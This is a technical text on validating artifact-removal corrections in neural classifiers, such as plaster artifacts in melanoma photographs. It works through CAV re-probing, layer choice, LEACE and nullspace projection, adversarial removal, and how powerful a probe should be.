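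### The layer before a linear head

If the head is a single linear layer, the output for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{a}(x) + b_k.$$

Each class output is a weighted sum of these activations, as is the score of a linear probe. The AUC of the best linear probe is therefore an upper limit on how well any class output can separate plaster images from clean ones. If the best probe reaches an AUC of only 0.55, no class output can do better on the same kind of images. However, the validator can only estimate the best probe from a limited sample.

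At earlier layers, a probe score of 0.5 does not prevent the head from detecting plasters. Suppose a unit is 0 for every clean image, and a plaster moves it to 1 in half the images and to −1 in the other half. Any linear probe on this unit has an AUC of 0.5. But the next layer could use one unit for the positive part and another for the negative part, and their sum would be 1 for every plaster image and 0 for every clean one. A high score at an early layer doesn't show that the information reaches the head either, since later layers may discard it.

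At the last hidden layer, the derivative of $f_k$ along a CAV is $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}$ for every image, so the TCAV score, which is the share of images with a positive derivative, is either 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers from their TCAV tests for this reason. A validator can report $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}$ instead, which is more informative than its sign. The RR-ClArC penalty at this layer is $(\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h})^2$, which is zero when the class weights are perpendicular to the CAV. Driving the penalty to zero leaves the activations unchanged.

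### Positions in the image

The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid, and the probe's score depends on how the validator turns the grid into a vector. Keeping every position gives the probe the most information, but the vector can be very long. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters on a grid of 7 by 7 positions, or 100,352 numbers. Keeping only the largest value or the average of each filter reduces the vector to 2,048 numbers.

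To see how much this choice can matter, suppose one filter produces a 7 by 7 grid whose cells vary independently with a standard deviation of one, and a plaster raises a single cell by five. The table gives the approximate AUC of a linear probe on this filter.

| Position of the plaster | Largest value | Average | All 49 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same cell | above 0.99 | 0.69 | above 0.99 |
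| Any cell, at random | above 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One cell when fitting, other cells when testing | above 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If the plaster can be anywhere, the best a probe on all 49 values can do is weight them equally, which is the same as averaging. If the plaster is always in one place in the photographs used for fitting, the probe gives weight only to that place and misses plasters elsewhere. Keeping positions helps with artifacts such as dark corners, because a probe given only the largest value cannot distinguish a dark corner from a dark lesion in the middle of the image.

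Nicolson and colleagues measure how much each image position contributes to a CAV by arranging the vector back into the layer's grid and computing the length of the part at each position. In a dataset of computer-generated shapes, CAVs fitted to images with red shapes on the left had most of their length on the left. They then trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while CAVs for stripes on the right often had scores that did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

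In their melanoma network, the CAV for dark corners had large values in the corners at earlier layers, as it should. The CAV for dark borders had large values mainly at the top, suggesting it might miss borders elsewhere. After they randomly flipped the probe images, the artifact CAVs became more accurate, but the dark-border CAV stayed lopsided. The same check would show whether a plaster CAV depends on the side of the photograph where plasters usually appear.

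For the layer before the head, the validator should combine positions the way the network does. A ResNet averages each filter over the grid and passes only these averages to its final linear layer. In the example above, a validator who took the largest value would report an AUC above 0.99, while the head could achieve at most 0.69 from the averages. The higher score is correct for the convolutional layer but overstates how much information about the concept reaches the head. VGG-16 does not average, and passes a grid of positions to its dense layers.

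### Why a vector from one layer does not carry over to the next

A plaster CAV at one layer and a plaster CAV at the next need not describe the same effect on the network, even if both separate the photographs well. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding one at the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other at the later layer:

$$g(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{v}_1) = g(\mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{v}_2 \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{a},$$

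where $g$ is the part of the network between the two layers. They prove that this is possible only if $g$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period $\mathbf{v}_1$. Networks are unlikely to have this form, because they use functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a plaster adds 1 to a unit that stood at 2, the ReLU's output rises by 1. If the unit stood at −0.5, the output rises by only 0.5. The same change at one layer thus becomes a different change at the next, depending on the rest of the image.

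In the same test on a ResNet-50 with the concept "striped", a difference remained even when the later vector was optimised to match the effect of the earlier one. The ordinary CAVs still matched each other better than random vectors did.

As a result, TCAV scores can contradict each other across layers. In the network trained on computer-generated shapes, the classifiers for shape concepts were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the score for crosses indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, for complete agreement. The average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for selected ImageNet classes and concepts. However, 23% of the agreement scores for the shapes and 14% of those for ImageNet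 were 0.5 or lower, which means that in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

In the melanoma network, the TCAV score for rulers indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, although the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than a percentage point. How accurately a CAV separates an artifact therefore doesn't indicate which layer's TCAV score to trust, and a validator should fit a new CAV at every layer instead of reusing one from an earlier layer.

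### Choosing and reporting layers

The validator should choose the layers before computing any scores on the corrected network. The main one should be the input to the final linear layer, because the AUC there limits what the final layer can use. If the correction cannot change those activations, it cannot have changed the layers before them, and the re-probing score is uninformative. The validator should then report that the score was fixed in advance and rely on tests of the classifier's output.

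If the correction can change the probed layer, the validator should also report the AUC at every other layer the correction could change, and at one frozen layer as a control. Each layer needs separate scores for the original network, the uncorrected network after the same fine-tuning, and the corrected network. The report should state whether the activations come from before or after the activation function, and how the validator combined them across positions.

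Nicolson and colleagues recommend using several layers, and they restrict their own analysis to CAVs with at least 90% accuracy on held-out images. This restriction makes sense for interpreting a CAV, since an inaccurate one may not represent its concept. In a corrected network, however, it would exclude the layers where the artifact had become hard to detect. A validator who wants such a threshold should use the original network to decide which layers pass.

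Choosing the main layer after re-probing can make an ineffective correction appear to work, which is a reason to fix it in advance even though the best layer depends on the artifact and nobody knows it beforehand. Suppose a correction has no effect on the activations' separability, and the measured change at each of 13 layers has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest fall would then be about 0.017 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which makes the bias smaller but does not remove it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe the layer as an additional hyperparameter and use the best-performing CAV for each artifact to find unlabelled artifact images. That use is reasonable because people can inspect the images afterwards.

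Choosing the layer where the original network scored highest is also biased, though less obviously. That score is probably high partly by chance, and not all of that chance error will carry over to the corrected network, so the AUC would tend to fall even without a correction. The validator can avoid both problems by choosing the layer on one set of photographs and measuring the change on another. If the claim is that the artifact is gone, the validator should also report the highest AUC among the layers that could change, next to the balanced reference network's AUC at the same layer. Choosing the highest AUC is biased too, but against the developer's claim.

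## What is left after one direction is projected out

P-ClArC edits the activations by a fixed formula, so a validator can work out on paper what a refitted probe could still find after the edit. Let $c = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ be the value of the reference point along the removed CAV $\mathbf{h}$. The edit can then be written as

$$\mathbf{a}'(x) = \mathbf{a}(x) - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x))\,\mathbf{h} + c\,\mathbf{h}.$$

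Every image now has the same value $c$ along $\mathbf{h}$. Take any probe direction $\mathbf{v}$ and split it into a part along $\mathbf{h}$ and a part $\mathbf{u}$ at right angles to it, so that $\mathbf{v} = \alpha\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{u}$. The probe's score on the edited activations is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}'(x) = \alpha c + \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x).$$

For the old vector, $\mathbf{u}$ is zero and every image ties, so its AUC is 0.5. For any other probe, the constant $\alpha c$ doesn't affect the ranking, so $\mathbf{u}$ ranks the images as it did in the original network. The refitted probe's AUC is therefore the best the original activations offered in the remaining directions, and this depends on which CAV the developer removed.

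### An example with two units

Suppose the activations of plaster photographs and clean ones both follow normal distributions. A plaster raises unit 1 by two and leaves unit 2 alone, and the two units share some unrelated variation, such as the redness of the skin. The difference between the group means and the covariance within each group are

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

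Along a direction $\mathbf{v}$, the group means differ by $\mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and each group has variance $\mathbf{v}^\top\Sigma\mathbf{v}$. The distance between the means in standard deviations, and the AUC that follows from it, are

$$d = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

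where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The filter CAV, $\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$, is the direction with the largest $d$ and is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. It subtracts 0.8 times unit 2's activation from unit 1's to cancel the variation they share, which reduces the variance to $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$. The means still differ by 2, so $d = 2/0.6 = 3.33$ and the AUC is $\Phi(2.36) = 0.99$.

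Projecting out the filter CAV, which points along $(1, -0.8)$, leaves only one direction in the two-unit space, the perpendicular $(0.8, 1)$. The means differ by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ along this direction. The variance is $0.64 + 1 + 2(0.8)(0.8) = 2.92$, so the standard deviation is 1.71. This gives $d = 0.94$ and an AUC of $\Phi(0.66) = 0.75$.

If the developer projects out the pattern CAV, $(1, 0)$, only unit 2 remains. Plasters don't affect the mean of unit 2, so the AUC is 0.50.

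| Activations | Probe direction | Difference in means | Variance | $d$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $(1, -0.8)$, the filter CAV | 2 | 0.36 | 3.33 | 0.99 |
| Original | $(1, 0)$, the pattern CAV | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Filter CAV projected out | $(1, -0.8)$, the old vector | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Filter CAV projected out | $(0.8, 1)$, refitted | 1.6 | 2.92 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Pattern CAV projected out | $(0, 1)$, refitted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

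The vector that detects plasters best is thus the worse one to remove. The filter CAV both detects plasters and cancels redness, and cancelling redness tilts it 39 degrees away from the direction in which a plaster moves the activations. Projecting out a vector at an angle $\theta$ to $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ leaves a mean difference of length $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert \sin\theta$, here $2 \times 0.625 = 1.25$. The tilt comes from the shared variation, so with a covariance of zero the filter and pattern CAVs would coincide and either projection would leave an AUC of 0.50. With a covariance of 0.5, projecting out the filter CAV would leave an AUC of 0.70.

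Real filter CAVs can be much further off. Projecting out a vector with a cosine of 0.10 to the mean difference, the figure Bareeva and colleagues found for a filter CAV and the true change, would leave 99.5% of the difference in place. This does not translate directly into an AUC, which also depends on the variation in the remaining directions. For normal distributions with equal covariance, and any number of units, the distance available to the refitted probe is

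$$d_{\text{after}}^2 = \boldsymbol{\delta}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta} - \frac{(\mathbf{h}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta})^2}{\mathbf{h}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{h}}.$$

In the example this is $11.11 - 10.23 = 0.88$, whose square root is again 0.94. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two terms cancel only if $\mathbf{h}$ is parallel to $\boldsymbol{\delta}$.

### When no linear probe beats a constant guess

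The last result does not require normal distributions. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the groups' mean activations differ. This holds for any loss that is convex in the probe's output, such as those of logistic regression and support vector machines. They call activations linearly guarded when no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

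One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For a probe with output $s(x) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x) + b$ and a convex loss, the average loss within each group is therefore at least the loss at the group's mean activation. If the two means are equal, the output there is the same for both groups, so the probe does no better than one that gives that output for every image.

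For the other half, suppose the means differ. Take a logistic regression that makes the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero, and let $\pi$ be the share of plaster photographs. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is

$$-\pi(1-\pi)\,\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

This isn't zero, so a small step along the mean difference lowers the loss, and some linear probe beats the constant guess.

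Belrose and colleagues then show that if an edit multiplies the activations by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant, the result is linearly guarded exactly when $P$ sends the mean difference to zero. P-ClArC sends only multiples of $\mathbf{h}$ to zero, so a single P-ClArC edit can guard against linear probes only if $\mathbf{h}$ is parallel to the mean difference, which makes $\mathbf{h}$ the pattern CAV.

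Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), also removes the mean difference but changes the activations as little as possible on average. For an artifact that is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{f}\cdot(\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{f}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad \mathbf{f} = \Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

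where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean over all images. The filter CAV $\mathbf{f}$ determines how much to subtract, and the pattern CAV $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ determines the direction. In the two-unit example, LEACE replaces unit 1 with its best estimate from unit 2, which is 0.8 times unit 2 plus a constant. Projecting out the pattern CAV sets unit 1 to a constant. Both leave an AUC of 0.50, but if the groups are equally large, the average squared change is 1.36 with LEACE and 2 with the projection to the overall mean. The smaller change matters to a developer who keeps the head's weights fixed, because the head then receives activations closer to those it learned from.

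The theorem is about convex losses and doesn't limit the AUC of every linear score, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose a unit is 0 for every clean photograph, 1 for 90% of plaster photographs, and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a logistic regression fitted to this unit gives it no weight and has an AUC of 0.5, but ranking the photographs by the unit's value gives an AUC of 0.9. A validator can spot when this might happen by plotting the projections onto the removed direction in the original network and looking for outliers among the plaster photographs.

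### Which photographs and which classes

The means are exactly equal only for the photographs used to compute them. After a developer projects out the pattern CAV, a linear probe refitted to the same photographs must score 0.5, whatever the network has learned about plasters. He and colleagues observed this with 85 pairs of face-photograph attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On new photographs, the average AUC was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. The validator should therefore re-probe with photographs that were not used to compute the removed vector.

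A second difficulty arises when the artifact is correlated with a class, as plasters are with moles. Suppose unit 1 is 1 in photographs with a plaster and 0 in clean ones, while unit 2 is 2 for moles and 0 for melanomas. The plaster photographs all show moles, so they are at $(1, 2)$. If half the clean photographs are moles and half melanomas, their mean is $(0, 1)$, and the mean difference is $(1, 1)$. This vector mixes the plaster with the diagnosis. After the developer projects it out, the remaining direction is $(1, -1)$, along which the clean moles score −2, the moles with plasters −1 and the melanomas 0. The overall means agree at −1, as the theorem requires, but among moles a probe separates plaster photographs from clean ones perfectly. If the developer had compared moles with plasters only to clean moles, the mean difference would have been $(1, 0)$, and projecting it out would have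 removed the plaster and kept the diagnosis.

He and colleagues found this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the artifact-like feature. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. They applied LEACE, without regard to diagnosis, to the outputs of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. A logistic regression that also received the diagnosis still ranked new images by tube status within the diagnosis groups, with an AUC of 0.606, down from 0.822. Sampling error accounted for some of the remaining signal. When they fitted the eraser to the same images they tested, which makes the overall means exactly equal, the AUC was 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. A version of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis reduced these to 0.502 and 0.483.

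In ISIC 2019, a developer can equalise the means only among photographs of moles, which does not show how a plaster shifts the activations of a melanoma photograph.

Even if two groups have equal means at the edited layer, their means can differ at the next layer, because a ReLU can turn variation that cancels on average into a difference between the groups. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues erase a concept from a whole network one layer at a time, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Fitting all the erasers on the original network and applying them together could leave part of the concept behind, because each edit changes the inputs of every later layer.

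### Removing coordinates and removing directions

An artifact can affect many units at once, so editing only the most affected ones may leave most of the separability intact. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested this on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, using face photographs labeled by gender, seven racial groups and nine age groups. CLIP represents each photograph by 512 numbers. An earlier method, SFID, ranks these coordinates by how much they help a random forest predict an attribute, then replaces the top 100 with fixed neutral values. Zhao and colleagues compared SFID with projecting out one, five or ten directions taken from the weights of successive logistic regressions. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a new linear probe trained after each edit.

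| Attribute | Random guess | Original | 100 coordinates replaced | 1 direction removed | 5 directions removed | 10 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| Race | 14.3 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| Age | 11.1 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |

Replacing almost a fifth of the coordinates lowered accuracy by less than one point for each attribute. Removing one direction lowered it only slightly more, but removing five lowered it a lot. After five, age accuracy may already be no better than always guessing the largest group, which would score more than 11.1% if the groups are unequal.

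Zhao and colleagues conclude that attribute information lies in a subspace of several directions. This is consistent with the theorem for race and age, because the differences between the means of the seven race groups can span six directions, and those of the nine age groups can span eight. Gender has only two groups here, so it has one mean difference, and projecting out that direction would have guarded gender on the fitting data. Ten projections still left 59.3%, probably because they used logistic regression weights, which are filter vectors. Zhao and colleagues did not try the mean difference.

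One projection can be enough even when an artifact affects many units. Suppose plasters raise all 512 units by the same small amount, the units vary independently with equal variance, and the best probe has an AUC of 0.95. Setting 100 units to constants lowers the AUC only to 0.93, but projecting out the mean difference, a single vector with 512 equal entries, lowers it to 0.50.

Removing more directions also damaged other information. Removing five race directions lowered the accuracy of gender and age probes by less than half a percentage point, but removing ten lowered gender accuracy from 94.7% to 68.3% and age accuracy from 60.2% to 47.5%. Zhao and colleagues removed five directions in their later experiments on classification, retrieval and image generation.

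### Repeated projection and when to stop

Zhao and colleagues took their directions from iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Null It Out* for removing gender and other attributes from representations of text. The developer trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute, projects out its weight vector, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group. Each new vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so for a two-group attribute each round removes one dimension.

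In the two-unit example, the first round removes $(1, -0.8)$ and leaves an AUC of 0.75. The second removes $(0.8, 1)$ and lowers the AUC to 0.50, but both units are now constant, so the head receives no information about the lesion. Projecting out the mean difference reaches 0.50 in one step and keeps unit 2.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, using 7,500 words close to "he" and 7,500 close to "she". A support vector machine's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man", was much less effective than removing learned ones and left accuracy at 80.7%.

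Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment with a single projection along the mean difference, which brought accuracy to 50.6%. Iterative projection needed 14 rounds to match it. They attribute the difference to the support vector machine, whose weights depend only on the points near the boundary between the groups. Two groups can therefore remain largely separable after its direction is projected out. The mean uses every point, though a few outliers can pull it away from the bulk of a group. Iterative projection can need even more rounds when there are more groups. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the internal activations of BERT, a language model. After 20 rounds of iterative projection, which removed 360 dimensions, a classifier still did better than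 always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues' stopping rule must be changed for plasters. It compares accuracy with the share of the larger group, but if 2% of the photographs show a plaster, always guessing "no plaster" is already 98% accurate, so a developer following the rule could stop at once. Using the AUC on held-out photographs avoids this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that a dataset can be guarded as a whole while one class in it is not. In their classification experiments, they trained each round on examples of a single randomly chosen class. For plasters, this would mean training every round on moles.

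Running extra rounds to be safe has a drawback, because every projection shortens the activation vectors until eventually nothing remains (*Shielded Representations*, 2023). Haghighatkhah and colleagues show that the late rounds may not be removing the attribute. After 35 rounds of removing gender, the correlation between word-vector distances and human judgements of similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489, but most of the change came from losing dimensions. Most of the increase came between rounds 8 and 14, when gender was already hard to detect, and one mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions gave a correlation of 0.478 on average.

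A developer can use the same comparison to decide when to stop. If projecting out the next classifier's vector lowers the held-out AUC no more than projecting out a random direction, further rounds only remove dimensions. If accuracy on the diagnosis starts to fall before then, the remaining plaster directions probably overlap with useful ones. Where a balanced reference network exists, the developer can stop earlier, when the AUC reaches that network's level. A developer who wants to guarantee that a linear head cannot use plasters has to lower the AUC to 0.5, and the mean difference works better for that.

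If a developer keeps projecting out directions until the AUC falls to a target, re-probing on the same photographs is no longer an independent check, because the low score was the condition for stopping. The validator then needs new photographs, and should also try a different kind of probe from the one that chose the directions.

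## How powerful the probe should be

Re-probing a corrected network can give different results depending on the type of probe. A linear probe may score 0.5 on activations in which a small neural network finds nearly every plaster, so a validator who tried only the linear probe would miss an artifact that later layers could still extract. But most image networks keep enough of the photograph for a very powerful probe to find a plaster, so a high score from such a probe is weak evidence that the correction failed.

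Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran into this second problem with text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, using data in which sentiment was unrelated to the author's race. A neural-network probe then predicted race from the network's activations with 64.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so the network had encoded race even though it could not help with the task.

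### Four kinds of probe

The simplest probe is the mean difference, or pattern CAV. Next comes the linear probe with a penalty on its weights, and the strength of the penalty matters more than it may seem. Ridge regression, for example, fits the artifact labels by least squares and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$. Its direction is proportional to

$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

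where $\Sigma$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ are the within-group covariance and the mean difference, as before, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With no penalty this is the filter CAV, and with a very large one it approaches the pattern CAV. In the two-unit example with a covariance of 0.8, the AUC is 0.99 without a penalty, 0.98 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.93 at $\lambda = 9$ and 0.92 in the limit. The activations are the same throughout.

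A kernel machine scores an image by its similarity to the images used for fitting:

$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i t_i K(\mathbf{a}(x), \mathbf{a}(x_i)) + b, \qquad K(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{a}') = e^{-\gamma\lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}'\rVert^2}.$$

In the earlier example, a plaster moves a unit from 0 to either 1 or −1, and every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, we can score each photograph by its average similarity to the plaster photographs minus its average similarity to the clean ones. Plaster photographs score 0.14 and clean ones −0.63, so the AUC is 1. The probe's flexibility depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is very large, each photograph is similar only to itself, so the probe memorises its examples and learns nothing that applies to new ones.

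A small neural network used as a probe learns its own combinations of units. In the same example, two hidden units are enough. With enough hidden units, the probe can approximate any function, but its score also depends on the random starting weights and the length of training.

| Probe | What a high score means | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | The average activations differ by more than the spread along that line | A linear probe could cancel unrelated variation and do better |
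| Penalised linear probe | Some weighted sum of the units separates the images | Later layers could combine the units nonlinearly |
| Kernel machine | Images with similar activations tend to share the artifact label | Irrelevant units could dominate the similarity |
| Small neural network | A few extra layers could compute the artifact from the activations | A larger probe or more images could find it |

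When photographs are limited, a more powerful probe often scores lower on held-out photographs than a simpler one, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. A validator should therefore not assume that the most powerful probe will score highest. With unlimited photographs, a probe that can represent everything a simpler one can would never score lower.

### An adversary at chance

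Some developers use a probe as part of the correction itself. In adversarial training, a second classifier $q$, the adversary, learns to predict the artifact label $t$ from the activations while the rest of the network trains to do its task and to make the adversary fail:

$$\min_{q}\; L\bigl(q(\mathbf{a}(x)), t\bigr), \qquad \min_{\text{backbone, head}}\; L\bigl(\tilde f(\mathbf{a}(x)), y\bigr) - \beta\, L\bigl(q(\mathbf{a}(x)), t\bigr).$$

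The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second aim. If the adversary ends at chance, the developer may conclude that the artifact is gone.

Elazar and Goldberg tested this conclusion on the tweets. After 50 epochs, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. They then froze the encoder, the part of the network that computes the activations, and trained a new classifier on its output. With the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets, the new classifier reached 56.0%. In a further test with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. An accuracy of 49% is as informative as 51%, since the guesses can be reversed, so the gap on the original tweets is five points. The gap was between five and nine points in all four combinations of task and attribute. Without adversarial training, the accuracy was 64.5%, so the training did remove some information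 about race.

Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the adversary had merely overfitted. They trained new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets, and these classifiers still recovered the attributes from the remaining 10%. Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

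The new classifier was no more powerful than the adversary, but it was trained on a fixed encoder. During adversarial training, the encoder keeps changing and only has to fool the adversary's current weights. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, in which one loss term penalised the network whenever the adversary gave a high probability to the correct label. When the attribute had only two values, training satisfied this term by making the adversary predict the opposite label, so a new probe could still find the information. The adversary's final accuracy has the same weakness as the score of the old plaster CAV after a correction that targeted it.

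The 2018 experiment used an LSTM encoder, a design that has since largely been replaced, but the same pattern has appeared in newer work. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, and wanted its activations to carry no information about the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform or the study that produced the sample. Their adversary was a neural network with several layers. To keep it strong, they updated it five times at each training step and the encoder twice. The correlation between the adversary's predictions and the true attributes fell during training, but a logistic regression probe trained afterwards still predicted the attributes better than one trained on shuffled labels. The probe's accuracy mostly declined as they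 gave the adversary more weight, though not steadily.

Paul and colleagues suggest two reasons why the new probe succeeded. The adversary may have been too limited, or some attributes may be correlated with age, so that the network cannot discard them without losing accuracy. The first explanation fits the result poorly, because the new probe was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than the adversary. Their evidence is less direct than Elazar and Goldberg's, because they measured the adversary by correlation on the training data and the new probe by accuracy. Still, a simple probe detected information that a complex adversary apparently no longer could, so a validator should fit a new linear probe, which takes little time, however complex the adversary was.

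### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which for a plaster label $t$ and activations $\mathbf{a}$ is

$$I(t; \mathbf{a}) = H(t) - H(t \mid \mathbf{a}).$$

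Here $H(t)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, in bits, and $H(t \mid \mathbf{a})$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but the average log loss of any probe $q$ is at least as large, so

$$I(t; \mathbf{a}) \;\geq\; H(t) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(t \mid \mathbf{a})\bigr].$$

The gap between the two sides is the probe's error. A better probe shrinks the gap, so on this view a deliberately weak probe only gives a worse estimate.

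The argument then becomes an objection to probing itself. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a variable can add information about something else, so a layer's activations hold at most as much information about plasters as the photograph does. They hold exactly as much if no two photographs have identical activations, because a perfect probe could then identify the photograph from its activations. Pimentel and colleagues make this point about the language model BERT and the sentences it processes, and conclude that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about BERT.

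Different photographs almost never produce exactly the same activations, whether the network is trained, untrained or corrected. P-ClArC sets every photograph's activations to the same value along one direction, but two photographs would become indistinguishable only if they also agreed in every other direction. An unlimited probe can use any information the network hasn't destroyed, which for ordinary photographs is nearly all of it, so it would find plasters as easily after the correction as before.

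Real probes don't reach this limit. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's vectors. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best, yet BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. They attributed the other results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite dataset. Even a researcher who tries to measure information ends up measuring how easily a given probe can extract it from a given number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work study this ease of extraction directly.

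### Information that a stated probe can use

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits this recommendation. Their motivating example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, each of which turns the activations, or an empty input $\varnothing$, into probabilities for the label:

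$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{a} \to t) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](t)\bigr] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[\mathbf{a}](t)\bigr].$$

The first term is the loss of the best constant guess, and the second is the loss of the best predictor that uses the activations. If half the photographs show a plaster, the constant guess has a loss of one bit per photograph. If the best logistic regression has a loss of 0.3 bits, the activations contain 0.7 bits that logistic regressions can use. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information.

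Usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says it is not, because computation only makes existing information easier to use. The two statements are compatible because the inequality holds for mutual information, not usable information. For the same reason, a correction can reduce what a given probe can use without changing the mutual information. After LEACE, for example, logistic regressions can use zero bits on the data LEACE was fitted to.

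This quantity is more useful to a validator because it can change when the network changes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also gives a version for single examples, the number of bits the input saves in predicting one label. It is negative when the predictor would do better without the input. A validator could rank plaster photographs by this number to see which ones the probe still detects after the correction, perhaps those with large or brightly coloured plasters.

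The definition of usable information requires the validator to name a probe family but doesn't specify which one to choose. A result of 0.1 usable bits for logistic regressions doesn't show how many bits neural network probes could use. Two other techniques help the validator judge whether a given family is too powerful.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to distinguish what a representation encodes from what the probe has learned by itself. Their probes labelled words with parts of speech. In the control task, as Pimentel and colleagues describe it, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

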